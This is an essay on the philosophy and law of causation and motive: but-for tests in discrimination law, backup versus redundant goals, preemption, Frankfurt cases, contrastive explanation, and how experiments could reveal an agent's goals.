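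Congress changed the rule in 1991 for claims of discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employee now establishes a violation by showing that one of these was a "motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the decision. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway is still liable, but it doesn't have to pay damages or reinstate the employee. A court can still order it to stop the practice and pay legal fees. The amendment separates the question of whether a motive contributed to a decision from the question of whether it changed the result.

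Congress made no such change to the law on age discrimination. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an employee must prove the employer would not have made the decision but for age. The burden never shifts to the employer, even if the employee shows that age was one of the employer's motives. In 2020, the Court took the same position on race discrimination in contracts, as the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock* explains.

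In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court returned to sex discrimination, and the majority relied on the but-for test although the easier 1991 standard was available. The majority wrote that the test "directs us to change one thing at a time and see if the outcome ...". It noted that an event can have several but-for causes, as when one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal. This is true when every factor was needed, like lightning and a match in a forest that burns only with both, but it doesn't help when each factor was enough by itself.

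Gerald Bostock said that the county had fired him for being gay. The Court imagined a woman in his place who was also attracted to men. The county would presumably not have fired her, so his sex was a but-for cause of his firing. Krishnamurthi (2022), in *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, welcomes the result but objects that the comparison changes sexual orientation as well as sex, since a woman attracted to men is heterosexual. We could equally imagine a woman attracted to women, whom the county might have fired too. Krishnamurthi and Mitchell Berman propose that when changing one fact forces a change in another, we should avoid changing facts known to have motivated the employer. The law professor Katie Eyer replies that sexual orientation consists of a person's sex and the sex they are attracted to, so it is not a separate fact.

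The table shows how each rule treats an employer that had one lawful and one unlawful reason, each sufficient for the decision.

| Rule | What the court imagines changed | Who has to prove what | Result for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mt. Healthy* (1977) | The protected conduct did not occur | Employee: it was a motive. Employer: same decision without it | Not liable |
| *Price Waterhouse* (1989) | The employer ignored the employee's sex | Employee: sex played a part. Employer: same decision without it | Not liable |
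| 1991 amendment | Nothing for liability; for remedies, the employer had no unlawful motive | Employee: it was a motive. Employer: same decision without it | Liable, but owes no damages |
| *Gross* (2009) | Age played no part | Employee: a different decision without it | Not liable |
| *Bostock* (2020), but-for test | The employee's sex is different | Employee: a different decision | Not liable by this test, but the 1991 route remains open |

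A strict but-for test is at its weakest when both sufficient reasons are unlawful. Suppose a firm dismisses a woman for her sex and her religion, either of which would have been enough. If we change only her sex, the firm still dismisses her for her religion, and vice versa, so changing one thing at a time would clear the firm on both counts. The *Price Waterhouse* rule would not clear the firm, because the court would set both unlawful reasons aside together, and the firm has no legitimate reason that would have been sufficient by itself.

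## Backup goals that would have taken over

An agent's second reason for an action may play no part in what the agent does now. In the *Groundwork*, Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers fairly because cheating them would be bad for business. Simmons (1989), in *Kant on Moral Worth*, discusses a version in which the shopkeeper charges fairly out of duty, but self-interest would have been enough if duty had been absent. On Simmons's reading of Kant, if the act has moral worth then self-interest "plays no part in bringing about the action". Duty is then the active goal and self-interest is a *backup goal*, whereas redundant goals are both active.

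Kant might object to calling duty a goal, because he thought an act's worth depends on the principle behind it, not on its result. For these tests, though, we can count the customer being treated honestly as an outcome the shopkeeper wants.

Suppose an experimenter convinces the shopkeeper that a customer knows the usual price and wants to pay double to support the shop. Honesty no longer requires her to charge the usual price. But other customers are watching and might take her for a cheat if she charged more, so she still charges the usual price out of self-interest. The removal test then wrongly suggests that honesty was never her goal.

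### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

In this structure, which theorists of causation call *preemption*, one cause produces a result that another would otherwise have produced. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives the standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, so the but-for test fails to count her throw as a cause.

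Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solve the problem by adding variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. In fact Billy's rock does not hit, and Halpern's modified definition lets us hold that fact fixed while supposing that Suzy never threw. The bottle then survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because if we suppose that he never threw, the bottle still shatters whichever other facts we hold fixed.

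We can write the shopkeeper's case in the same way. Let Duty be 1 if honesty requires the usual price, and let Profit be 1 if the usual price is good for business.

- DutyActive = Duty
- ProfitActive = Profit × (1 − DutyActive)
- Fair = max(DutyActive, ProfitActive)

Under the second equation, self-interest is active only if duty is not. Under the third, she charges the usual price if either goal is active. On an ordinary day, Duty and Profit are both 1, so DutyActive is 1, ProfitActive is 0 and Fair is 1.

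If we change Duty to 0, ProfitActive becomes 1 and Fair stays at 1. But if we hold ProfitActive at 0, its actual value, changing Duty to 0 also changes Fair to 0. Her price therefore depends on duty when the backup can't take over.

Self-interest is not a cause of her price, because when Duty is 1, Fair is 1 whatever the value of Profit. It is also not part of a cause, as each of two redundant goals would be. Changing Duty and Profit together changes the price, but the pair is not minimal, because changing Duty alone is enough when ProfitActive is held at 0.

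### Why the price does not distinguish them

To see what an observer could learn from the shopkeeper's prices, we can substitute the first two equations into the third:

Fair = max(Duty, Profit × (1 − Duty))

Fair is 1 if Duty is 1, and otherwise equals Profit. This is equivalent to Fair = max(Duty, Profit), so she charges the usual price if duty or self-interest favours it. A shopkeeper with two redundant goals follows the same rule.

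| Duty favours the usual price | Profit favours it | Active goals if profit is a backup | Active goals if both are redundant | Usual price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Duty | Duty and profit | Yes |
| Yes | No | Duty | Duty | Yes |
| No | Yes | Profit | Profit | Yes |
| No | No | None | None | No |

The two shopkeepers differ only in the first row, and only in which goals are active. Removing or guaranteeing the outcomes, separately or together, moves us from one row to another, but the last column is the same for both shopkeepers in every row, so more trials would not help tell them apart.

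Even intervening on the active goals themselves would not distinguish the shopkeepers if we recorded only the price. Suppose a drug could keep self-interest inactive. Both shopkeepers would then overcharge if duty were inactive too, but not otherwise. Halpern's method gives different verdicts on them because it holds self-interest at its *actual* value, which is 0 for one shopkeeper and 1 for the other. We would have to know which goals were active before we could apply it.

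Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of intention gives the wrong result here. The shopkeeper would stop charging the usual price only if we guaranteed both honest treatment and good business, so the two outcomes form a minimal set. The definition therefore counts good business as one of her goals, even if it is only a backup.

Halpern's own work contains a warning about relying on the equations. In his forest fire example, either the lightning or the match would have been enough to start the fire. Suppose we add a variable that is 1 if there is a match and no lightning, and say that the forest burns if there is lightning or if this variable is 1. The equations now have the same form as the shopkeeper's, and the definition counts only the lightning as a cause. Halpern defends this result on the grounds that a model with the extra variable suggests we care only about whether lightning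 was responsible.

That defence does not carry over to goals, because whether self-interest influences the shopkeeper today cannot depend on which variables someone chose to put in a diagram. ProfitActive has to stand for something in her that we could detect, at least in principle.

Dyrkolbotn makes a related objection to Halpern and Pearl's treatment of the bottle. Their model makes Billy perfectly accurate, so he misses only if Suzy has already broken the bottle. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we have to imagine that she does not throw and Billy misses anyway, even though in the model he would then hit it. Dyrkolbotn concludes that "preemption requires proof", and that without this requirement we cannot meaningfully distinguish preemption from overdetermination. For goals, this means we need some evidence that the second goal was inactive, beyond the fact that the first would have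 been enough.

### Evidence beyond whether the act occurs

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* suggests recording whether the bottle stayed intact, was shattered by Suzy's rock, or was shattered by Billy's. Another option it gives is to record when each rock was thrown and when the bottle shattered. An experimenter can likewise record how and when an agent acts.

A backup goal may take time to engage. Suppose the shopkeeper normally names her price at once, but when honesty no longer determines the price, she hesitates while she considers what the other customers will think. The hesitation suggests that self-interest was not already active. But surprising news also makes people hesitate, so the experimenter needs to compare this delay with the delay after equally surprising news that does not affect the active goal. A very quick backup might cause no measurable delay.

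Two goals that favour the same act may favour different ways of doing it. A shopkeeper who wants a reputation for honesty has a reason to count out the change where everyone can see it, while one who cares only about treating the customer honestly does not, though she may do so from habit.

Making an action more expensive can also provide evidence, because two active goals may together justify a cost that neither would justify alone. When wood was so expensive that a fire cost 6, the person with two active goals, each worth 4, still lit one. A person for whom light counts only when the fire gives no heat would not, because an ordinary fire would be worth 4 − 6 = −2. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof assumed that either goal alone was enough for the act, and at this price neither is. Not lighting the fire is therefore evidence that the two goals weren't both active, but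 lighting it doesn't show that both were active before the price rose. The person may have started to think about light only because heat alone no longer justified the cost.

The experimenter can also look for situations in which the two goals favour different acts. Simmons considers what the shopkeeper would do if she had cornered the market and could overcharge without losing business. If she still charged fairly, duty would outweigh profit. If she overcharged, profit would outweigh duty when the two conflict, but duty might still have been her only active goal when they agreed, because the conflict itself may activate a goal that was inactive before.

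The most direct evidence would come from inside the agent. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) imagines a man whose face has always twitched when he was about to choose one option and never when he was about to choose the other. If each goal had a sign like this, an experimenter could learn the signs on occasions when only one goal could produce the act, then look for them when both could. This assumes that a sign means the same thing on both kinds of occasion. A sign that someone has merely thought of an outcome would not be enough, because the shopkeeper can notice that honesty is good for business without acting for that reason.

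### A design for the hearth

Delay and manner can be used together to tell an active goal from a backup. Suppose earlier tests have shown that a person lights a fire if it will give either heat or light, but not if it will give neither. We want to know whether both goals are active on an ordinary evening or light is only a backup.

The experimenter uses the hood and the stove door again. A small screen beside the hearth keeps the light from reaching the person's chair but lets the warmth past. Moving the screen takes a moment and serves no purpose except to let the light through.

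Each evening, as the person kneels to light the fire, the experimenter truthfully tells them what it will provide. On ordinary evenings, the experimenter says only that someone has swept the chimney, so the person hears some news every evening. The table gives invented results that would support each hypothesis.

| What the person learns | Heat and light both active | Heat active, light a backup |
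|---|---|---|
| The chimney is clean | Fire after 15 seconds, screen moved | Fire after 15 seconds, screen left |
| The fire will give no heat | Fire after 15 seconds, screen moved | Fire after 40 seconds, screen moved |
| The fire will give no light | Fire after 15 seconds, screen left | Fire after 15 seconds, screen left |
| The fire will give neither | No fire | No fire |

If we recorded only whether there was a fire, the two columns would be identical. The first row is the most informative because it shows what the person does when nothing has disturbed either goal. In the next two rows, the person moves the screen when light is the only benefit and leaves it when the fire gives no light, which confirms that moving the screen is a good sign of wanting light.

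The delay provides a separate check. In this example, a person who lights fires only for heat takes 25 seconds longer when the fire gives no heat, because they have to think of another reason to light it. There is no such delay when the fire gives no light. If heat were the backup instead, the delay would come when the fire gave no light.

Either measure could mislead us by itself. News that the room will stay cold might make anyone pause, and a person who wants light might not bother with the screen. The evidence is much stronger if the two agree. The experimenter should also keep the evenings without heat or light rare and unpredictable. Otherwise the person may start thinking about light before kneeling down, and the experiment will have turned the backup into an active goal.

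### Does a second motive detract from an act?

Philosophers disagree about whether the shopkeeper's second motive affects the moral worth of her act. Kant seems to say that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty. Friedrich Schiller joked that, on this view, someone who enjoys helping friends should try to despise them first.

Richard Henson's *What Kant might have said* (1979) argues that Kant could have had two ideas of moral worth. Nicol (2000), in *The Fate of Overdetermined Actions in Barbara Herman's Analysis*, explains Henson's names for them. A "battle citation" goes to an agent who did their duty when their other motives were indifferent or opposed to it. A "fitness report" requires only that the motive of duty was present and would have been enough by itself, even if other motives would have been enough too. On the fitness report, self-interest does not detract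 from the moral worth of the shopkeeper's act.

The fitness report seems to go further, because it does not depend on whether duty was active. East Carolina University's *About the Groundwork* describes a version in which someone who acts from inclination still earns moral worth if duty would have been sufficient without the inclination. A backup goal could then give an act moral worth without helping to cause it.

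In *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981), Barbara Herman replied that the agent must actually act on the motive of duty. As Nicol explains, Herman distinguishes incentives from motives. An incentive is something that could count in favour of an act, and it becomes a motive only when the agent takes it as a reason for acting. The shopkeeper's act can have moral worth if profit remains only an incentive, but not if it is one of her motives.

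Herman also requires that the act be right because the agent cared about doing right, not by accident. Notes from Pomona College on her article give the example of a sympathetic person who wants to help someone struggling with a heavy box. If the box contains stolen art, the same sympathy leads to a wrong act. Herman proposes that duty often works as a *limiting condition*, which allows people to act on other motives only when the act is permissible. The notes question the example, because a sympathetic person might also think of the victims of the theft.

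Backups and limiting conditions are detected by different tests. If the helper stopped feeling sympathy but still carried the box, duty could be a backup. Duty could be a limiting condition if the helper put the box down on learning that it was stolen. A person's sense of duty might play either role without playing the other.

Simmons thinks that Henson and Herman both treat duty too much like a force that competes with other forces. On his account, a morally worthy agent adopts a principle, such as always being honest, that does not depend on what she happens to want. He also separates the worth of an act from the worth of a person. A parent who feeds a child from love, but would do so on principle if love failed, performs an act without moral worth but is still a morally worthy person. This is an attractive answer to the question about backups because a readiness to do one's duty can count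 in a person's favour even when it did not cause the act.

Recognising such a principle is harder. Simmons holds that the shopkeeper has adopted it only if she would have been honest on that occasion even with a monopoly. He allows that if she later gains a monopoly and overcharges, she may have been committed to honesty before and changed since. He acknowledges that we need some way to tell this change from a commitment that was never sincere.

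*Kant on duty in the groundwork* (2012) discusses a more basic objection to Herman, raised by Noa Latham. Latham argues that we cannot make sense of an agent who has several motives but is moved by only one, so an act has moral worth only if duty is the agent's sole motive. The paper replies that the answer depends on how Kant's theory of freedom treats motives. It argues that if motives always act as causes, Herman's position fails, but we can still identify a criterion for when duty determines an act despite other motives.

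The bottle example shows that a sufficient cause can play no part in the result, but human motives may not work like the rocks. If having a motive for an act always means being moved by it to some extent, a sufficient second motive is never merely a backup.

Nicol raises another difficulty for Herman. On Herman's view, a shopkeeper who acts from both duty and kindness gets no moral credit, but a greedy one who grudgingly does her duty gets some. If kindness is only an incentive for the first shopkeeper, she gets credit too. Her moral worth then depends on whether kindness is redundant with duty or only a backup, and nobody could tell which from her prices.

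### Frankfurt's intervener

Frankfurt used backups to attack the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In one example, Jones decides to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his earlier decision. Frankfurt argues that the threat does not reduce Jones's responsibility, because it did not lead him to act.

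Avoiding the penalty is a backup goal for Jones. Frankfurt admits that it would be very hard to know whether Jones acted for his own reasons, because of the threat, or from both motives, each sufficient on its own. Watching whether Jones acts would not be enough to tell, for the reason given in the indistinguishability proof.

Because someone might object that Jones could still have defied the threat, Frankfurt replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act but prefers not to interfere. Black watches Jones make up his mind. If Jones were about to decide against the act, Black would use a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain to make him do it. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black, although he could not have done otherwise.

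In Frankfurt's example, Black is a backup outside the agent, Jones. If an experimenter removed all of Jones's own reasons for the act, Black would step in and Jones would still perform it. The removal test would therefore find no goal, even though Jones acted for reasons of his own. If the experimenter also holds Black inactive, as he actually was, removing Jones's reasons changes what Jones does.

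John Martin Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) accepts that responsibility may not require control, but denies that Frankfurt thereby showed that responsibility is compatible with determinism. In a later positive account, Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask whether the process that actually produced the act would respond to different reasons, and whether it is the agent's own. Jones's ordinary deliberation would respond to a good reason not to act, provided that we ignore Black's device, but a compulsion caused by Black's potion would not. Like Halpern's method, this account sets aside processes that did not operate.

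Carolina Sartorio thinks this still relies too much on what would have happened. In *Causation and Free Will*, she argues that whether someone acts freely depends only on the actual causes of the act. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) states the worry behind her view, which is that an agent's ability to respond to different reasons seems not to explain what the agent did if the agent never had occasion to use it.

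Sartorio still wants to distinguish people who are sensitive to reasons from those who are not, so she includes absences among the actual causes. The fact that nobody has offered £100 not to drink a cup of coffee is one of the causes when a non-addict drinks it, but not when an addict does. Similarly, Jones acts partly because there was no strong reason against it, even though Black would have made him act if there had been one. Some philosophers reject the whole approach, including Moya (2017), who argues in *Free Will and Open Alternatives* that freedom depends partly on being able to choose or act otherwise.

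This debate is mainly about freedom and responsibility, but it affects what we can conclude from a test for goals. The two shopkeepers would charge the same prices in every situation, yet they act for different goals. So an act's goal must depend on more than when the agent would perform it. Sartorio's emphasis on the actual causes fits this conclusion, but we usually have to intervene to find out what those causes are. To learn whether a missing offer helped to cause someone's coffee drinking, we would make the offer and see whether they put down the cup. If Black wanted them to drink the coffee, we would learn nothing from making the offer until we had stopped him from interfering.

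## The choice of alternative and baseline

Every test for goals compares what the agent did with something else the agent could have done. In the fire example, the alternative is obvious because the person either lights the fire or doesn't. But many choices have more than two options, and the goal a test finds can then depend on which rejected option we use for the comparison.

Ordinary questions about reasons work the same way, since "why did she do it?" usually means "why did she do this rather than that?" Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 7* (2017) retells an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of, for example, corner shops. According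 to Snopes, Sutton denied ever giving this reply, but the example doesn't depend on whether he did.

In *Contrastive Statements* (1972), Fred Dretske showed that stressing a different word can change the question. His character Clyde will inherit a fortune if he marries in time, but he likes living alone. He marries Bertha, an archaeologist whose work keeps her away for most of the year. The inheritance explains why Clyde *married* Bertha, but not why he married *Bertha*, since any wife would have secured it. He chose her because she would rarely be at home. Her absences don't explain why he married at all, because he would have had even more solitude as a bachelor.

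Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, argues against philosophers who hold that "why this rather than that?" is just two questions, why this happened and why that did not. The argument builds on an example from Peter Lipton, whose preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out. Gijsbers imagines someone who hates contemporary plays and loathes older ones even more. This preference explains which play he saw, but not why he went to the theatre. When we ask why he saw one play rather than the other, we can take it for granted that he went to one of them, which we can't do when we ask only why he saw the play he did.

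Other philosophers build the contrast into causation itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* explains that on Christopher Hitchcock's account, causal claims have the form "c rather than c* causes e". Jonathan Schaffer adds an alternative for the effect, giving "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*". We can then say that the prospect of an inheritance, rather than none, caused Clyde to marry Bertha rather than stay single. The prospect of a wife who was usually away, rather than usually at home, caused him to marry Bertha rather than someone else.

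Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, applies a similar account to intentional action. An explanation must identify what in the agent's beliefs or desires led the agent to make one choice rather than an incompatible alternative. If that had been different, the agent would have chosen differently.

### Taxi, bus or staying at home

Suppose Nora can go to a meeting by taxi or by bus, or stay at home. Attending is worth 10 to her, and arriving early is worth another 3 because she can have coffee with a friend beforehand. The taxi costs 4 and gets her there early. The bus costs 2 and gets her there just in time. Staying at home costs nothing.

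- Taxi: 10 + 3 − 4 = 9
- Bus: 10 − 2 = 8
- Staying at home: 0

Nora takes the taxi. The table shows what each option is worth when we guarantee one of the taxi's benefits. If she stays at home, a video link could let her attend, and her friend could come round for coffee.

| What Nora gets in any case | Taxi | Bus | Staying at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Attending | 9 | 8 | 10 |
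| Arriving early | 9 | 11 | 3 |

If the alternative is taking the bus, arriving early is a goal but attending the meeting is not, because the bus would also have got her there. Attending becomes a goal if the alternative is staying at home. Arriving early is then not a goal, because coffee with a friend would not make up for missing the meeting.

The removal test gives the same result. If heavy traffic made the taxi no earlier than the bus, the taxi would be worth 10 − 4 = 6, which is less than the bus but more than staying at home. If someone cancelled the meeting but the friend was still waiting, the taxi would be worth 3 − 4 = −1, which is more than the bus (−2) but less than staying at home.

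An experimenter who watches Nora doesn't have to choose the comparison in advance. Ward and colleagues' utility-based definition includes a reference set, but their behavioural definition depends only on whether the agent's policy changes. Nora switches to the bus if we guarantee the coffee, and stays at home if we guarantee attendance. Each switch reveals both a goal and the alternative relative to which it matters.

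However, the result depends on which options she has. During a bus strike, guaranteeing the coffee would leave her with a choice between 9 and 3. She would take the taxi, and we would fail to detect her wish to arrive early. If she had to travel to the office whatever happened, we would fail to detect her wish to attend.

### Options left out and options put in

When we calculate goals from an agent's utilities, we have to choose the reference set ourselves. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* gives an example in which we miss a goal by choosing a small set. An agent can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, save George, or do nothing. Each person saved is worth 10 to him, ruining the shoes is worth −10.5, and the time and trouble of either rescue are worth −1. Saving Tom and Jim is therefore worth 20 − 10.5 − 1 = 8.5, and saving George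 is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so he saves George.

If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the test finds that he acted to save George. It doesn't find that he acted to protect his shoes, because doing nothing would not have ruined them either. If we add the option of saving Tom and Jim, the test does find that he acted to protect his shoes, because with the shoes safe in any case, saving the two men would be worth 19, more than the 9 from saving George.

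Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include the option of saving Tom and Jim because society would regard saving two people as the moral choice. But suppose the agent never noticed Tom and Jim. The utilities are the same, so the calculation still implies that he acted to protect his shoes, which he never thought about. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by lending him a pair of boots without drawing his attention to anyone. He would then save Tom and Jim if he had weighed saving them, but would still save George if he hadn't noticed them.

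The relevant alternatives are the options the agent believed were available. If Nora had not heard about the bus strike, she may have chosen the taxi over a bus that was not running, and she would still have chosen the taxi to arrive early.

Adding an option can also hide a goal. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a philanthropist, Daniel, can fund a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, or one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme has an overhead of 1. The first programme is therefore worth 8, the second 6, and doing nothing 0, so Daniel chooses the first.

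Compared with doing nothing, both the schools and the clinics are goals. If we guaranteed him only the schools, doing nothing would be worth 5, and if we guaranteed only the clinics, it would be worth 4. If we guaranteed both, it would be worth 9, which is more than the first programme is worth, so the two form a minimal set.

Suppose we add the second programme to the reference set. With 5 schools guaranteed, it would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, also more than the first programme. Guaranteeing the schools is now enough by itself to make an alternative better, so the larger set is no longer minimal. The test therefore leaves out the clinics, although Daniel cares about them as much as before. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this result by comparing his choice only with the default of doing nothing.

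Another remedy is to keep both alternatives but test them separately. The goal is then schools when the alternative is the second programme, and both schools and clinics when the alternative is doing nothing. The mistake came from looking for one minimal set across both comparisons.

*Causation and contrast classes* supports separating the alternatives. It argues that a causal claim with several alternatives is well defined only if all or none of them are related to the effect in the right way. By that standard, the claim that Nora took the taxi to arrive early "rather than take the bus or stay at home" is not well defined, because arriving early matters only in the comparison with the bus.

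### How much to remove or guarantee

Outcomes such as warmth vary in amount, so the experimenter also has to choose a level. In the guarantee test, the experimenter might provide no warmth, the usual amount, or the amount the fire would have produced. Suppose the room is at 10°C without a fire, which is worth 0 to the person, and a fire warms it to 20°C, which is worth 4 as before. The other rooms in the house are usually at 14°C, which would be worth 1 in this room. Light is still worth 1 and the fire still costs 3.

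In the guarantee test, the heating keeps the room from falling below the chosen temperature, but a fire can still warm it to 20°C. In the removal test, a faulty chimney keeps a fire from warming the room above the chosen temperature. Each cell gives the value of lighting a fire, the value of not lighting one, and whether the person lights one.

| Chosen level | Guaranteed as a minimum | Set as the most a fire can achieve |
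|---|---|---|
| 10°C (no added warmth) | 2, 0: yes | −2, 0: no |
| 14°C (the usual amount) | 2, 1: yes | −1, 0: no |
| 20°C (what the fire would produce) | 2, 4: no | 2, 0: yes |

Guaranteeing the usual amount suggests that the fire is not for heat, while guaranteeing the amount the fire would have produced shows that it is. If the other rooms were usually at 18°C and that was worth 3, the removal test would mislead instead. Guaranteeing 18°C would stop the person from lighting a fire, but limiting the fire to 18°C would not, because the fire would still be worth 3 + 1 − 3 = 1.

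In the formal definitions, the intervention guarantees the outcome that the chosen action would have produced. This has the advantage of leaving the value of the chosen action unchanged, so if the agent's preference changes, it is because an alternative has improved.

Guaranteeing more than the action would have provided can turn the test into a bribe. Suppose some lamps come on only while the hearth is unlit, and their light is worth 3 instead of 1. Leaving the hearth unlit would then be worth 3 and lighting the fire 2, so the person would stop lighting it. Light would look like a sufficient reason for an ordinary fire, even though the person was choosing better light than the fire gives.

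No added warmth seems the natural level for the removal test, but what that means depends on the alternative. In the hearth example it means 10°C, the temperature without a fire. For Nora, not arriving early could mean arriving just in time, as she would by bus, or missing half the meeting. Removing more than the taxi's advantage over the bus would also remove some of the value of attending. The usual amount is the right level for a narrower question, such as why someone wants this room warmer than the rest of the house.

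### Whether goals depend on the observer

Suppose one investigator reports that Nora took the taxi to attend the meeting, and another reports that she took it to arrive early. They studied the same person on the same day and differ only in which alternative they compared with taking the taxi. Nora's goal may therefore seem to depend on the investigators rather than on her.

But the two reports don't conflict once each investigator names the alternative. Nora took the taxi rather than stay at home in order to attend, and she took it rather than the bus in order to arrive early. Both claims are true whoever asks. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, makes a similar point about causation. He thinks events can be connected in many ways, so he objects to the idea of a single causal relation, but not to the idea that there are objective facts about how events are connected. Investigators choose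 which question to ask about Nora, but her options and what she cares about determine the answer.

There are also effects that no choice of alternative can turn into goals. For example, Alice doesn't care about the charity newsletter, so guaranteeing that she gets it wouldn't make any alternative to donating more attractive to her.

Investigators still need a policy for reporting goals, and there are at least three.

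Investigators can report the contrast by naming the alternative every time, as in "Nora took the taxi rather than the bus, to arrive early". This prevents false disagreements and helps with prediction, since we can see that Nora may change her mind if the buses get faster. Investigators still have to decide which alternatives are worth asking about.

**The test can use only the options the agent considered.** This ties the answer to the agent's own deliberation and keeps the shoes out of the explanation when the agent never noticed Tom and Jim. But it can miss goals that the agent takes for granted. If Nora considered only the taxi and the bus, and never thought of skipping the meeting, attending would not count as a goal of her journey, even though she would stay at home if someone offered her a video link. People who act from habit may not have considered any alternatives.

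**Collecting goals over all alternatives** finds both of Nora's goals, but it also finds some that nobody would mention. Suppose there is a car outside her house with the key in it. Stealing it would get her to the meeting early for free, which is worth 13, but she would be arrested, which is worth −50. If she were sure to avoid arrest, theft would beat the taxi, so compared with theft, she took the taxi to avoid arrest. This is true in a sense, but it is a strange explanation of why she took the taxi if she never thought of stealing the car.

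Reporting the contrast is the safest policy because it leaves nothing out. The options the agent considered are a good guide to which contrasts to report, as long as we also include not acting at all. Without that option, we would miss Nora's wish to attend. Collecting goals over every alternative is more useful for listing what an agent cares about than for explaining a particular act.

### The chairman and the environment

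Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also allow a reference set based on what people expect. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, instead of one that pays the same and pleases his parents. If we compare his choice with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If everyone expected him to take the other job and we compare his choice with taking that job, he intends only to impress her.

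Expectations also affect Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measures of praise and blame. Suppose Bob does nothing and Tom lives. Bob could have shot Tom, so his inaction made a difference to Tom's survival compared with that option, but it would be odd to praise him for it. They therefore measure praise against a default action, such as doing nothing, and blame against every action the agent could have taken.

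Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, found that norms also affect whether people call a side effect intentional. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In both, the chairman of a company hears that a new programme will increase profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other. The chairman says he doesn't care about this effect and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the predicted effect occurs.

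When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of people said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally. A second experiment, with 42 people, used a story about a lieutenant who cared only about capturing a hill. When his order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 70% said he had not taken them out of it intentionally. *The Knobe Effect* reports that other researchers have replicated the pattern with different stories, in different cultures and at different ages.

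The tests for goals give the same result for the chairman's two side effects. His goal in both stories is profit, and he does not care about the environment, so guaranteeing the harm or the help would not make any alternative more attractive to him.

Defenders of normal baselines say the difference arises because people compare the chairman's attitude with the one they expect him to have. Knobe later developed this idea with the philosopher Dean Pettit. We expect a decent chairman to be reluctant to harm the environment and at least a little pleased to help it. Compared with these expected attitudes, his indifference looks like a willingness to do harm in the first case and a lack of interest in helping in the second.

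Another possibility is that people say "intentionally" because they want to blame the agent. Knobe's participants gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad, but only 1.4 for praise when it was good. These ratings correlated with their judgements about intention (r = 0.53). Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman accept the finding about how people talk, but doubt that it shows what people mean by an intentional action.

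Even if the explanation in terms of normal attitudes is right, it does not follow that the harm was one of the chairman's goals. Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, not what he started the programme for, which the story already states. The normal baseline in this explanation is also an attitude, whereas a reference set contains actions, so choosing a different alternative would not reproduce the effect. Knobe warns that ordinary language doesn't settle whether side effects are intentional.

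A removal test would distinguish the chairman in Knobe's story from one who also wanted to harm the environment. Suppose an engineer offered a filter that would protect the environment without reducing profits. Knobe's chairman would start the programme with or without the filter, but the other chairman would turn the filter down.

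## Satisficing, thresholds and other ranges without response

Knobe's chairman would start the programme with or without the filter, which suggests that he does not want to harm the environment. But an action that stays the same is weaker evidence than one that changes. People may act as before because they don't care about an outcome, or because they care but the experimenter's change was too small to make another action worthwhile. An *insensitive range* is a range of interventions over which behaviour stays the same even though the outcome is a goal. Such a range has at least four causes.

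### Four ways to miss a goal

The first cause is a shortage of options. The mouse on the ice, for example, still goes right when the chance that the cheese is there falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Going right now succeeds with probability 0.55 and going left with probability 0.45, so the advantage of going right has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.10, but right is still the better of the only two options. If the mouse had to push past a barrier to go right, and this reduced the value of going right by 0.2, it would go right before the change (0.50 against 0.30) and left after it (0.35 against 0.45).

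The second cause is that the agent already has enough. Imagine a householder who wants at least 100 logs for the winter and usually gets 150 from a supplier. One year the supplier brings 120, and the householder still orders from him again. If he had brought 90, the householder would have looked for someone else. Getting the logs is a goal in both cases, but the householder's behaviour changes only when the delivery falls below 100.

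Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes people who choose in this way. Simon imagined someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. This boundary is the seller's *aspiration level*, and economists call looking for an option that meets it *satisficing*. If a buyer's offer drops from $25,000 to $16,000, the seller still sells. An experimenter who tried only those two prices might conclude that the seller doesn't care about money.

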